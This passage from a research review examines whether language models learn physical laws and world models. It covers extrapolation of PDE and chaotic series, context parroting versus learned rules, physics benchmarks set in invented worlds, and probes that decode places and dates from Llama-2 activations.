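In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), Bao, Boullé and colleagues extended the test to partial differential equations. These describe quantities that vary in space and time, such as the temperature along a rod. Their main example was the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how the components of a metal alloy separate. They wrote the values at 14 points along a line as three-digit numbers, separating points with commas and moments with semicolons. Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights then continued the series.

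The team describes three stages as the number of time steps increases. In the syntax-only stage, with two steps, the models put the commas in the right places but gave implausible values. In the exploratory stage, between two and ten steps, the models' uncertainty peaked while their accuracy improved quickly. In the consolidation stage, from about ten steps on, their predictions became more confident and more accurate.

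The stages describe only the models' output, not how the models produce it. The first stage also varied between models, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was already very uncertain with two steps. Confidence wasn't always a sign of accuracy. When the Llama models continued a series for ten steps from their own predictions, their uncertainty fell while their errors grew.

The error in predicting one step ahead was roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of time steps. This scaling is weak evidence of learning because the simulated period always lasted 0.5 time units, so more steps also meant shorter steps and less change to predict. A program that repeats the last row would improve at about the same rate. With enough context, the two larger models made errors about ten times smaller than such a program did, which is better evidence of learning. In longer forecasts, the Llama models also did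 much better than a linear formula fitted to the same rows.

Bao, Boullé and colleagues also simulated heat spreading through an insulated rod, where the total amount of heat stays constant. The largest Llama model's predictions kept the total nearly constant, and more closely than standard numerical methods did on the same coarse grid. The team sees this as a sign that the model can pick up a conservation law from the prompt. However, every row in the prompt has almost the same total, so a program that repeated any of them would conserve heat just as well.

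### Three masses and a signal for energy

These studies looked only at predictions. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) also looked inside the model. The researchers simulated three masses connected in a line by two springs and gave the positions to Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a physics simulator and that the data came from a coupled mass-spring system, then listed the positions at between 32 and 512 moments. For each of the next 32 moments, they supplied the true positions of two masses and the model predicted the third mass's position. Its errors fell as the context grew.

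The team recorded the model's activations (5,120 numbers per layer) just before each prediction. They then calculated how strongly each activation correlated with the kinetic energy of the moving masses, the potential energy of the springs, and the difference between the two, called the Lagrangian. (The linear probes that other researchers have used to decode places and dates combine many activations instead.) The highest correlations were in the middle layers and increased with the length of the context. They were also higher in larger Qwen3 models, although two other families of models, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, had different patterns across their layers.

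As a control, the team calculated correlations with random values on the same scale as the total energy, and these were low. But the total energy stays constant throughout each simulation, so the 20 successful runs in the analysis contain only 20 different energies. The team reported the 30 highest correlations in each layer. With 20 energies and 5,120 activations, the top 30 could reach about 0.6 by chance. A fair control would therefore use one random value per run. If each of the 640 predictions had its own random value, chance correlations would reach only about 0.1, which is too low for a fair comparison. Song and colleagues specify only the scale of the random values, not whether they varied within a run. The results for kinetic and potential energy are stronger evidence, because these energies change throughout each run and the problem affects them much less.

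The team also compared the successful runs with 20 in which the model's predictions failed badly. In the failed runs, the correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian were lower, while those with the third mass's position were higher. This might mean that the model predicts well when it represents energy and badly when it only tracks the numbers in the prompt. But in most failed runs the model's output had become nearly constant, and the team acknowledges that the difference could be specific to this kind of failure.

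To test whether the model uses the activations that correlate with energy, Song and colleagues estimated how much each activation contributed to the predicted digits. They multiplied the activation by the rate at which the digits' log-probability changes with it. In the middle layers of successful runs, activations that correlated more strongly with energy also tended to contribute more. This relationship was almost absent in failed runs, and for the position of the third mass.

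This is some evidence that the model uses information related to energy, but it is weaker than the evidence from Othello, where researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board. Song and colleagues considered a similar test but say it is unclear how to edit a continuous physical quantity inside a language model.

It is also unclear what the model would use the energy for. Masses on springs keep returning to nearly the same positions, so the model could predict the third mass by finding an earlier moment when the masses were in a similar state. Kinetic energy would help it find a good match because it depends on speed. A model could therefore have an activation that correlates with energy without having learned any law of motion.

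### Copying what followed the closest match

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned this strategy into a program. It takes the last few values of a series, finds the most similar earlier stretch, and copies the values that followed it. They call this context parroting. The program has no physics built in and needs no training.

The logistic map without noise shows how well this can work. The current value determines the next one, so the program only needs to match a single value. Suppose a series ends at 0.300 and the closest earlier value is 0.310. The program then copies the values that followed 0.310:

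| Steps ahead | True value | Copied value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the match) | 0.300 | 0.310 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.834 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.539 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.404 | 0.174 |

The first prediction is off by only 0.015, even though the program doesn't contain the formula. After five steps, chaos has made the forecast nearly useless.

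Copying also explains why longer contexts help. If the prompt contains twice as many values, the closest match will be about half as far away on average, so the error in the next value will be about half as large. In systems with more dimensions, close matches are rarer. Zhang and Gilpin show that the error should follow

error ∝ L^(−1/d)

where L is the length of the context and d is the dimension of the region that the trajectory fills, which can be a fraction. If d is 2, the context has to be four times as long to halve the error. They measured how quickly the program's error fell in a large collection of simulated chaotic systems, and the results were close to this prediction (a rank correlation of about 0.85). A power law like the one that Liu, Boullé and colleagues found in Llama-2 is therefore what we should expect from copying. Zhang and Gilpin note that their explanation doesn't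 yet cover strongly random systems such as the Markov chains.

Zhang and Gilpin also compared the copying program with six forecasting models trained on large collections of time series, including Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Given 512 values of context, copying was the most accurate across 135 chaotic systems. In one set of tests, its forecasts stayed accurate for an average of 2.15 Lyapunov times, compared with 1.68 for Chronos and 1.07 for TimesFM. (A Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.) Copying also predicted measurements from real electronic circuits better than all six models, but two of them were slightly better on a simulated turbulent flow. Chronos was more accurate than copying when the context was short, so it must use other strategies too. Zhang and Gilpin point to its ability to continue a local trend.

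*A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) objects that copying can only produce cycles and so can't reproduce chaos, which never repeats exactly. Zhang and Gilpin had anticipated this objection, arguing that with a long context the cycle can be long enough to look chaotic over any practical forecast. The objection matters for simulating a system's long-term behaviour but has little bearing on the language model studies, in which the models mostly predict one value or a few dozen.

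### Do language models copy?

None of the models that Zhang and Gilpin tested were trained on text, so their results apply to language models only by analogy. The analogy is with induction heads, transformer components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off all the induction heads in three language models that were predicting artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Language models thus rely on copying for some sequences, though the sequences in this study didn't come from a physical system.

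*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) provides more direct evidence by tracing which parts of a prompt influence a prediction. When Llama-3.2 continued series from the logistic map and from the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, it attended to earlier stretches that resembled the latest one.

A model that attends to several matches at once could also have predicted the correct spread in the noisy logistic map. Whenever the series passes close to 0.3, the next value lands near 0.819, with the right amount of scatter. By combining these next values, a model would get a good estimate of the spread without calculating a slope. Zhang and Gilpin show that a version of copying that averages over all earlier stretches, giving more weight to closer matches, has the same form as a simplified attention mechanism.

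Llama-2's results on random drift are also easier to explain by copying than by a learned rule. In the simpler kind of drift, each step has the same distribution wherever the series is, so a forecaster using this rule could learn from every earlier step. Copying helps only if the series has been near its current value before, which may rarely happen when it drifts.

However, simple copying doesn't explain everything that language models do with numbers. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested Qwen and Llama models on sequences in which each symbol depends on a hidden state, so the odds for the next symbol depend on more than the last one. The language models beat programs that count what followed the last one, two or three symbols. In many settings they came close to the best possible accuracy, especially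 when the sequences were fairly predictable and the hidden state soon became independent of its distant past. But in some of those settings a short stretch of recent symbols contains nearly all the useful information, so flexibly matching stretches might be enough to reach that accuracy.

The alloy experiments are clearer evidence against copying whole rows. An alloy that is separating doesn't normally return to an earlier state, so the row most similar to the latest one is usually the row just before it. The copying program predicts whatever followed that similar row, which is the latest row itself, so it would predict no change. This is the same as repeating the last row, which the larger Llama models beat by a factor of about ten. The models may still have used a simple method that the team didn't test, such as extending the latest change at each point.

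A language model can also copy the differences between numbers rather than the numbers themselves. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues on sequences whose increments follow a repeating pattern, such as 3, 5, 10, 12, 17. By replacing activations inside Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues showed that the model stores the differences between neighbouring numbers and uses them to continue the sequence. Here it would predict 19, which hasn't appeared before, but it would still be repeating a pattern from the prompt.

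### A test that copying would fail

A clearer way to distinguish copying from a learned rule is to ask for a prediction from a value outside the range covered by the context. With r = 3.9, the logistic map soon stays between 0.095 and 0.975. Suppose a new series starts at 0.05. The formula gives 0.185 as the next value, but the copying program would find its closest match near 0.095 and predict about 0.335.

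This test isn't strict enough to show that a model knows the formula, because extending the curve in a straight line from 0.095 gives 0.193, which is nearly right. A stricter test would show the model only pairs of current and next values in which the current value is above 0.5, then ask what follows 0.2. The correct answer is 0.624, but copying the nearest pair or extending the curve in a straight line would give about 0.975, because the curve is flat at 0.5. To answer correctly, the model would have to work out that the curve is a parabola.

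Nobody seems to have run this test on a language model. Liu, Boullé and colleagues considered mapping Llama-2's predictions for every x between 0 and 1, but decided against it because adding values from outside the trajectory would have made the series incorrect. Using separate pairs instead of one continuous series would avoid that problem. They argued instead that Llama-2 had probably learned the map about as accurately as their small neural network, since the two made similar errors. But similar errors on values that appear in the series are weak evidence about the rest of the range.

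The closest experiments use small transformers trained on dynamical systems rather than text. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports that a two-layer transformer trained on one system could forecast a different one without retraining. The model used several past values to reconstruct parts of the system's state that the series doesn't show directly, and identified regions where trajectories stay for a long time. This is more sophisticated than copying the closest match, but forecasting a new system from its own history is a different task from predicting from a region that this history leaves out. In *Test-Time Forecasting*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) still say it is an open question whether foundation models for dynamical systems learn forecasting strategies that generalise, though their own transformers, which apply the same computation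 repeatedly, did forecast systems unlike those in training.

Zhang and Gilpin suggest two other tests that a model can't pass by copying. One is to predict how a system behaves under conditions that produce a different kind of behaviour. For instance, the logistic map settles into alternating between two values at r = 3.2, but is chaotic at 3.9. A prompt could show several series labelled with values of r that all lead to regular cycles, then ask for one at 3.9. The other test is to infer a quantity that the series doesn't show. Researchers use this kind of test when they ask language models to work out forces from an orbit.

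## Stating a physical law and applying it

Any current language model can recite Newton's law of gravitation. Researchers can test whether a model also uses the law by giving it a problem that the law would solve but that doesn't mention gravity. Vafa and colleagues tried this with three commercial language models in 2025, to accompany their experiment on the orbit transformer.

### Ten unnamed numbers per orbit

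Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro five orbits of 450 points each. For ten points on each orbit, the prompt included the size of the gravitational force without saying what the number was. The models had to supply the number for the other 440 points. Most of their answers were poor, and symbolic regression on the answers didn't recover Newton's law.

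The task is easy for anyone who thinks to measure the planet's distance from the star. Suppose two of the labelled points are 0.8 and 1.2 AU from the star, and their numbers are 2.25 and 1. The distance grows by a factor of 1.5 while the number shrinks by a factor of 2.25, which is 1.5 squared. The number is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and one label is enough to calculate the numbers for the rest of that orbit.

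A model could even have done fairly well without any law, because the force at a given place on an orbit is always the same. For an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.2 and ten labels spaced at equal angles around the star, copying the nearest label would give an average error of about 4 per cent and a maximum of about 13 per cent. A model that does much worse than this has failed to use a simple pattern as well as a physical law, and both failures might have the same cause.

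The amount of arithmetic is one possible cause. Five orbits leave 2,200 numbers to fill in, and even a person who knew the law might start guessing partway through. Another possible cause is that the prompt didn't say what the numbers meant. Withholding this was the point of the test, but physicists usually know what they have measured, and Newton knew he was looking for a force. It would also have made a success ambiguous. Sunlight also weakens with the square of the distance, so a model could have got every answer right by using the law for light.

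A better version would test each model under four conditions, with and without the word "force" and with and without the ability to run code. If adding the word alone corrected the answers, the models would be able to use the law but not to identify where it applies. If running code corrected them, the errors would be mostly arithmetic.

The test also used only five orbits, and so only five pairs of masses, which is too few to determine how a model's predicted force depends on mass. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

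### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Two members of Vafa's team also worked on a study that found a similar gap outside physics. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time, but often failed to recognise examples of the same concepts or produce their own. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

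The title of "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" refers to the villages of painted fronts that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Exams for people usually work because someone who can define a concept can normally also apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this can't be assumed of a model whose misunderstandings differ from human ones. If they are right, a model's correct statement of Newton's law is weak evidence that it can apply the law.

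### Worlds with different laws

Another drawback of tests that use real physics is that a model may recall the right answer from memory, because its training text contains so many solved exercises. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, avoids this by describing worlds that follow different laws. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at each of three worlds.

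In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) rather than mass times acceleration, so a steady push produces a steady speed and an object stops the instant the push ends. The next world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier bodies fall faster, flames rise because that is their nature, and the heavens follow their own rules. In the hardest, called Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1 per cent of its value each second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup and the radius of a marble's orbit.

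The prompts never stated these rules. They described 10 to 12 things that an observer would see, such as a block that moves at its full pace from the moment someone starts pulling it. The models then went through four stages:

- *Induction*: find a set of rules that explains the observations.
- *Formulation*: rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them.
- *Prediction*: use the rewritten rules to predict what happens in new situations.
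- *Review*: look for mistakes in the first three stages.

Each stage was a new session, and the model carried over only its own written answers. Two language models marked the work, and a person settled their disagreements. An attempt passed if it got the first three stages right. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised, without needless repetition.

| World | Induction right | Formulation right | Predictions right | Passed overall |
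|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Claude passed three attempts in the F = mv world and two in Aristotle's. GPT-5.5 passed two and four, and Gemini one and none.

The overall score for F = mv understates how well the models did the physics. GPT-5.5 got all three stages right in all five attempts, and three of those attempts failed only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Zhang reports that Gemini fell back on F = ma in four of its five attempts at induction, but its later predictions were right in three of those four. Applying F = ma would have led it to predict that an object keeps speeding up under a steady push. So in this world the models were better at applying the law than at stating it, the reverse of what the Potemkin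 study found.

Strict marking may explain part of this. Zhang banned words such as "inertia" and "density", and a model broke the rule even if it mentioned a banned idea only to reject it. In Aristotle's world, Claude lost marks for calling some bodies "denser". It also failed an attempt by predicting that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air. The expected answer was Aristotle's view that such a chamber can't exist. But none of the eight rules the markers looked for at the induction stage mentions empty space, so Claude's answer seems reasonable.

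### One per cent per second

Decay World produced the clearest failures. Of the 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. Zhang emphasizes that no prediction had the wrong direction, but the direction was easy to guess because everything in Decay World shrinks.

The wrong sizes are more informative, because Zhang traces most of them to energy, a concept from ordinary physics that does not appear in the observations. For example, in one observation a weight on a spring starts with a swing of 10 centimetres, and 100 seconds later the swing is 3.7 centimetres. That fits a swing that loses 1 per cent per second, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.37. Applying the 1 per cent loss to the energy instead gives the wrong size, because a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing. The swing would then lose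 only about half a per cent per second, and after 100 seconds it would still be 6.1 centimetres.

A model that makes this mistake has stated the new law correctly but calculated with an old one. The mistake is good evidence of a gap between stating a law and applying it, because the wrong number shows which law the model used instead.

The score of zero partly reflects strict grading. Each attempt included four numerical questions, and one wrong answer was enough to fail it. If each answer independently had a 62 per cent chance of being right, only about one attempt in seven would have all four right.

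Decay World's laws may also contradict each other. Zhang keeps ordinary gravity, under which a body in a smaller orbit moves faster, so the orbit's radius and the body's speed can't both shrink by 1 per cent per second. An invented world has an exact answer key only if its laws are consistent, and consistency is harder to guarantee for a rule that applies to everything than for a single changed equation.

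The models usually missed their own mistakes. Across the three worlds, 30 attempts contained an error in the first three stages, and in 22 of them the model's review reported none. According to Zhang, the review stage received only the model's earlier answers, so a model could spot a contradiction between its rules and its predictions but couldn't check the rules against the original observations. Even so, the missed errors are a reason not to rely on a model's claim that it has applied a law correctly.

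Zhang's models also had to work with the observations they were given. In *NewtonBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, models choose their own experiments. A model picks inputs to a system governed by an altered version of a known physical law, sees the results and proposes a formula. The strongest models could discover altered laws, but they did much worse when the system was more complicated or the measurements were noisy.

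Access to code sometimes made the stronger models worse at this task, because they stopped exploring once they found a formula that fitted fairly well. Code might therefore help less than expected with Vafa's unnamed forces, since a model still has to think of the right variable even when code does the arithmetic.

### Research physics and robot control

Despite these failures, language models have also produced results that few physicists could match. Anthropic (2026) describes a calculation about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Physicists wanted a formula for the gluons' amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a collision is. They had worked out the amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions become far longer with each gluon added.

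OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions, noticed a pattern and conjectured a short formula for any number of gluons. The physicists hadn't found this formula themselves. A second system built on GPT-5.2 then derived it independently and proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning.

This is much harder than filling in the forces on an orbit, but it also requires different skills. The models were working within a known theory and had exact expressions rather than unexplained numbers. They found a new consequence of known laws. A model can do this very well and still fail to identify a known law that explains a set of numbers, much as a student can do well in an exam on gravity but not think of gravity outside the classroom.

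Controlling a simulated robot would come closer to using physics unprompted, since nobody would tell the model which law to apply. But the model could succeed without relying on a law, by observing the results of its actions and correcting them. Halving the simulator's gravity without telling the model would be a better test. A model that had learned how motion depends on gravity should adjust all its movements within a few steps, including those it hasn't yet tried under the new gravity.

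### Could a model have invented general relativity?

All of these tests have answers that were already known or could be checked within an existing theory. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious one as a test of artificial general intelligence. As Zhang describes it, an AI system would receive all the knowledge that existed before 1911 and try to arrive at general relativity on its own. Einstein completed this theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915.

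Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, doubts that current language models could do anything like this. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from given rules, induction is finding a general rule in many cases, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't perform the kind of abduction that led to general relativity.

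Part of Zahavy's argument is that machine learning improves a model by reducing its errors, and in 1907 Newton's theory made almost none. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy expects that a system built to compress data would also have added a planet, because curved space complicates a theory before simplifying it.

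The other part concerns physical experience. Einstein started from the thought that a person falling from a roof doesn't feel gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are the same thing within such a box, which is the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached it by simulating a physical experience, which language models lack the means to do. Zahavy suggests that they might acquire the means from interactive world models, in which a system could, for example, cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens.

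Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, and might even have saved him time. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. It took them two years to find the mistake. Zahavy thinks a machine could find such errors by systematically testing which assumptions to drop.

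### Doubts about the doubts

The argument from data is weaker for a language model than for a system that learns only from measurements. Text from before 1911 includes physicists' complaints about their theories as well as their data. According to Zahavy, Einstein was motivated by a conflict between two theories: Newton's, in which forces act instantly at a distance, and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find such contradictions in the literature. Zahavy also cites Vafa's orbit transformer as a warning that networks rely on shortcuts, but that network was trained only on planets' positions, without any physics text.

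The argument from the body is a new form of the grounding objection. Millions of people have written about falling, and it is an open question whether a model can reason from their descriptions to the equivalence principle. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces a test of a related ability, abduction, in which models must infer the hidden hypotheses that explain observed behaviour. The paper describes models' capacity for abduction as poorly understood.

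Zhang's F = mv world also requires an explanation that fits a dozen sentences, and GPT-5.5 found one in every attempt. But Zahavy grants that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does for a patient's symptoms, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. The idea that force produces speed is very old, and many physics students still believe it, so finding it again doesn't require a new concept.

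The 1911 cutoff in Hassabis's proposal is a bigger problem for settling this dispute, because a model trained on everything known before then could read about the equivalence principle. Einstein had his thought about the falling person in 1907 and published the principle in a review article soon afterwards. By Zahavy's own account, much of what remained was work that machines do well, although the model would still have to think of describing gravity by curved geometry, as Einstein did in 1912. To test whether a model can make the jump to the equivalence principle, the training data should end in 1906.

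Either version would at least avoid a problem that affects most claims of discovery by AI. Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can verify that a model's finding is new if its training data are secret and unsearchable. A strict cutoff would solve this, provided that no later material slipped in. This is hard to ensure because a scanned book from 1905 may come with a modern introduction, and one sentence about curved space could reveal the answer. The people who write the prompts also know the expected answer, so they would have to avoid steering the model toward it.

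A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. The model might fail from too little training text rather than an inability to make the jump. A useful control would be to ask the same model to make discoveries that required a smaller jump, such as consequences of special relativity that physicists worked out after the cutoff. If it managed those but not general relativity, Zahavy's explanation would become more plausible.

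A success would be easier to recognise, because the model's equations would have to reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity and account for the drift in Mercury's orbit without the hypothetical planet Vulcan, as Einstein's did in November 1915.

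## Places and dates decoded from language models

A language model that fails to apply a physical law might still encode where places are and when people lived, and researchers can test this by comparing its activations with known coordinates and dates. Much of the current debate goes back to Gurnee and Tegmark, who tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Meta's Llama-2 models.

### Reading a map from place names

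Their largest dataset contains 39,585 places from around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views in three years. Another contains 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude, or for the year of death, to the activations at the last token of each name. On names left out of the fitting, the probes had these R² scores:

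| What the probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of newspaper headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes' scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and levelled off after that. Probes made from small neural networks did barely better than linear ones. Adding a question about the coordinates to the prompt also made little difference, which suggests that the model retrieves a place's location whenever it processes the name.

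Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that these scores could mislead. The model might contain no coordinates, only a separate yes-or-no signal for each country, such as "in France" or "in Peru". A linear probe could multiply each signal by the country's latitude and add up the results. Every place would then land at the centre of its country, and the plot would look like a map. But the probe would have learned the latitudes from the researchers, not from the model.

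### What knowing the country is worth

Country labels can produce a very high R² because most countries are small compared with the world. Take two cities in Norway and two in Kenya:

| City | True latitude | Country average | Cities swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trondheim | 63.4 | 61.65 | 59.9 |
| Oslo | 59.9 | 61.65 | 63.4 |
| Nairobi | −1.3 | −2.65 | −4.0 |
| Mombasa | −4.0 | −2.65 | −1.3 |
| R² | | 0.998 | 0.991 |

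The squared deviations of the four cities' latitudes from their average add up to about 4,144. If a predictor puts both cities in each country at that country's average latitude, its squared errors add up to about 10, so its R² is 0.998. Even a predictor that swaps the latitudes of the two cities in each country has an R² of 0.991.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well country alone predicts the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's places. Assigning each place the average coordinates of the training places in its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than the largest Llama-2 model's score of 0.91, so that score doesn't show that the model encodes where places are within a country.

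Barenholtz also replaced each of the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions with the average of its predictions for all places in the same country. This supplies the correct country but removes all differences between places within it. The R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so correcting the country raised the score more than discarding the probe's information about positions within countries lowered it.

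For historical figures, predicting the date of death from the correct century alone gives an R² of almost exactly 1. This is less damaging, because putting people in the right one of nearly thirty centuries already requires a fairly detailed timeline. But the same doubt applies, since the model might have a separate signal for each century and the probe might supply their order.

### A blurred map from word associations

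To find out how much of this information is available without a language model, Barenholtz repeated the probes on static word embeddings. These give each word a single vector, learned from which other words occur near it in a large body of text. The vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, so nothing processes the words in order or in context.

Word associations contain a surprising amount of geography. Barenholtz found that the vectors of eastern places tend to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places are closer to American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. Southern places are closer to "dengue". None of these words states a coordinate, but a probe can combine many weak hints. (Why the associations form such regular shapes is a separate question about the statistics of text.)

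Averaging word vectors gives Paris in France and Paris in Texas the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The next table compares these representations on the places and people that have such a vector. Barenholtz calculated the within-country correlation by subtracting each country's average from the predictions and from the true coordinates, then correlating what was left. The country oracle would score 0 on this measure.

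| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | Median error, places | R², death year | Median error, death year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
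| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On the full datasets, averaged word vectors had an R² between 0.42 and 0.59, depending on the embedding and the task. The article vectors matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on death years. Barenholtz also applies the same baseline to published claims about pain and emotion, and concludes that accurate decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words.

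Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same R² on places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Very large errors lower R² sharply, so Pythia is probably closer for most places and much further off for a minority. Llama-2-7B is better on both measures. Its median error is 758 km, about the distance from London to Zurich, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors, about the distance from London to Moscow.

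Llama-2-7B's advantage comes mostly from processing the name in context. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to a name's tokens before any processing, the probes did only about as well as on static embeddings.

The comparison also gives the article vectors two advantages, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Wikipedia2Vec starts from the correct article, whereas a language model has to identify the place or person from a name. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. The article vectors therefore show that associations can support a score of about 0.8, but not that Llama-2 relies on the same associations.

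### Order inside the borders

Barenholtz doubts that Llama-2-7B has a map mainly because the correlations within countries are low. The correlation for latitude is 0.36, which accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation within countries.

Another analysis by Barenholtz suggests that the activations contain more of this order than the original probe recovered. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the country. A new probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23. The original probe was fitted to minimise error over the whole world, which probably favoured separating countries. When Barenholtz also removed what averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and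 0.39.

Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States support the same conclusion. Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.80 there can't come from sorting places by country, since all the places are in one country. Barenholtz didn't rerun the test on this dataset.

However, state labels could play the same role for the United States as country labels do for the world. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) used probes to search for the functions of a place's coordinates that were easiest to predict from Llama-2-7B's activations, rather than probing only for latitude and longitude. The best function was easier to predict than either. After Modell rotated the top 32 functions to make them easier to interpret, many picked out individual states. For release dates, the equivalent functions separated the decades.

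This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that models may store locations as a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail, with each place represented as a combination of the nearest points. If the mesh is fine enough, accuracy alone can hardly distinguish it from a map. The important difference is whether the model itself represents which regions are near each other or the probe adds that information.

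### Leaving out whole regions

Researchers can test whether the layout of the regions exists only in the probe by fitting the probe without any places from one region, then checking where it puts them. If the layout exists only in the probe, the probe should not be able to place the missing region correctly.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time, then tested them on places in that country. The error for each place was the share of all places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely raised the error, from 0.115 to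 0.119.

They consider this weak evidence that the model has its own layout, because labels for larger regions could produce the same result. For example, a probe trained without data from Portugal could still use a signal for southern Europe.

Barenholtz ran a harder test that left out whole continents, and every representation failed. Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the average. When the Americas were left out, its median longitude error was 152 degrees.

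The longitude result is less damaging than it looks, because a linear probe would also fail on a network that stored a perfect globe. Suppose a network stored each place as an exact point on a sphere, using three coordinates, and researchers fitted a linear probe for longitude to places spread evenly along the equator from 20° W eastwards to 180°. The probe would put a place at 100° W at 80° E, on the opposite side of the world. It fails because longitude jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific, while the probe's output, a weighted sum of the three coordinates, changes smoothly.

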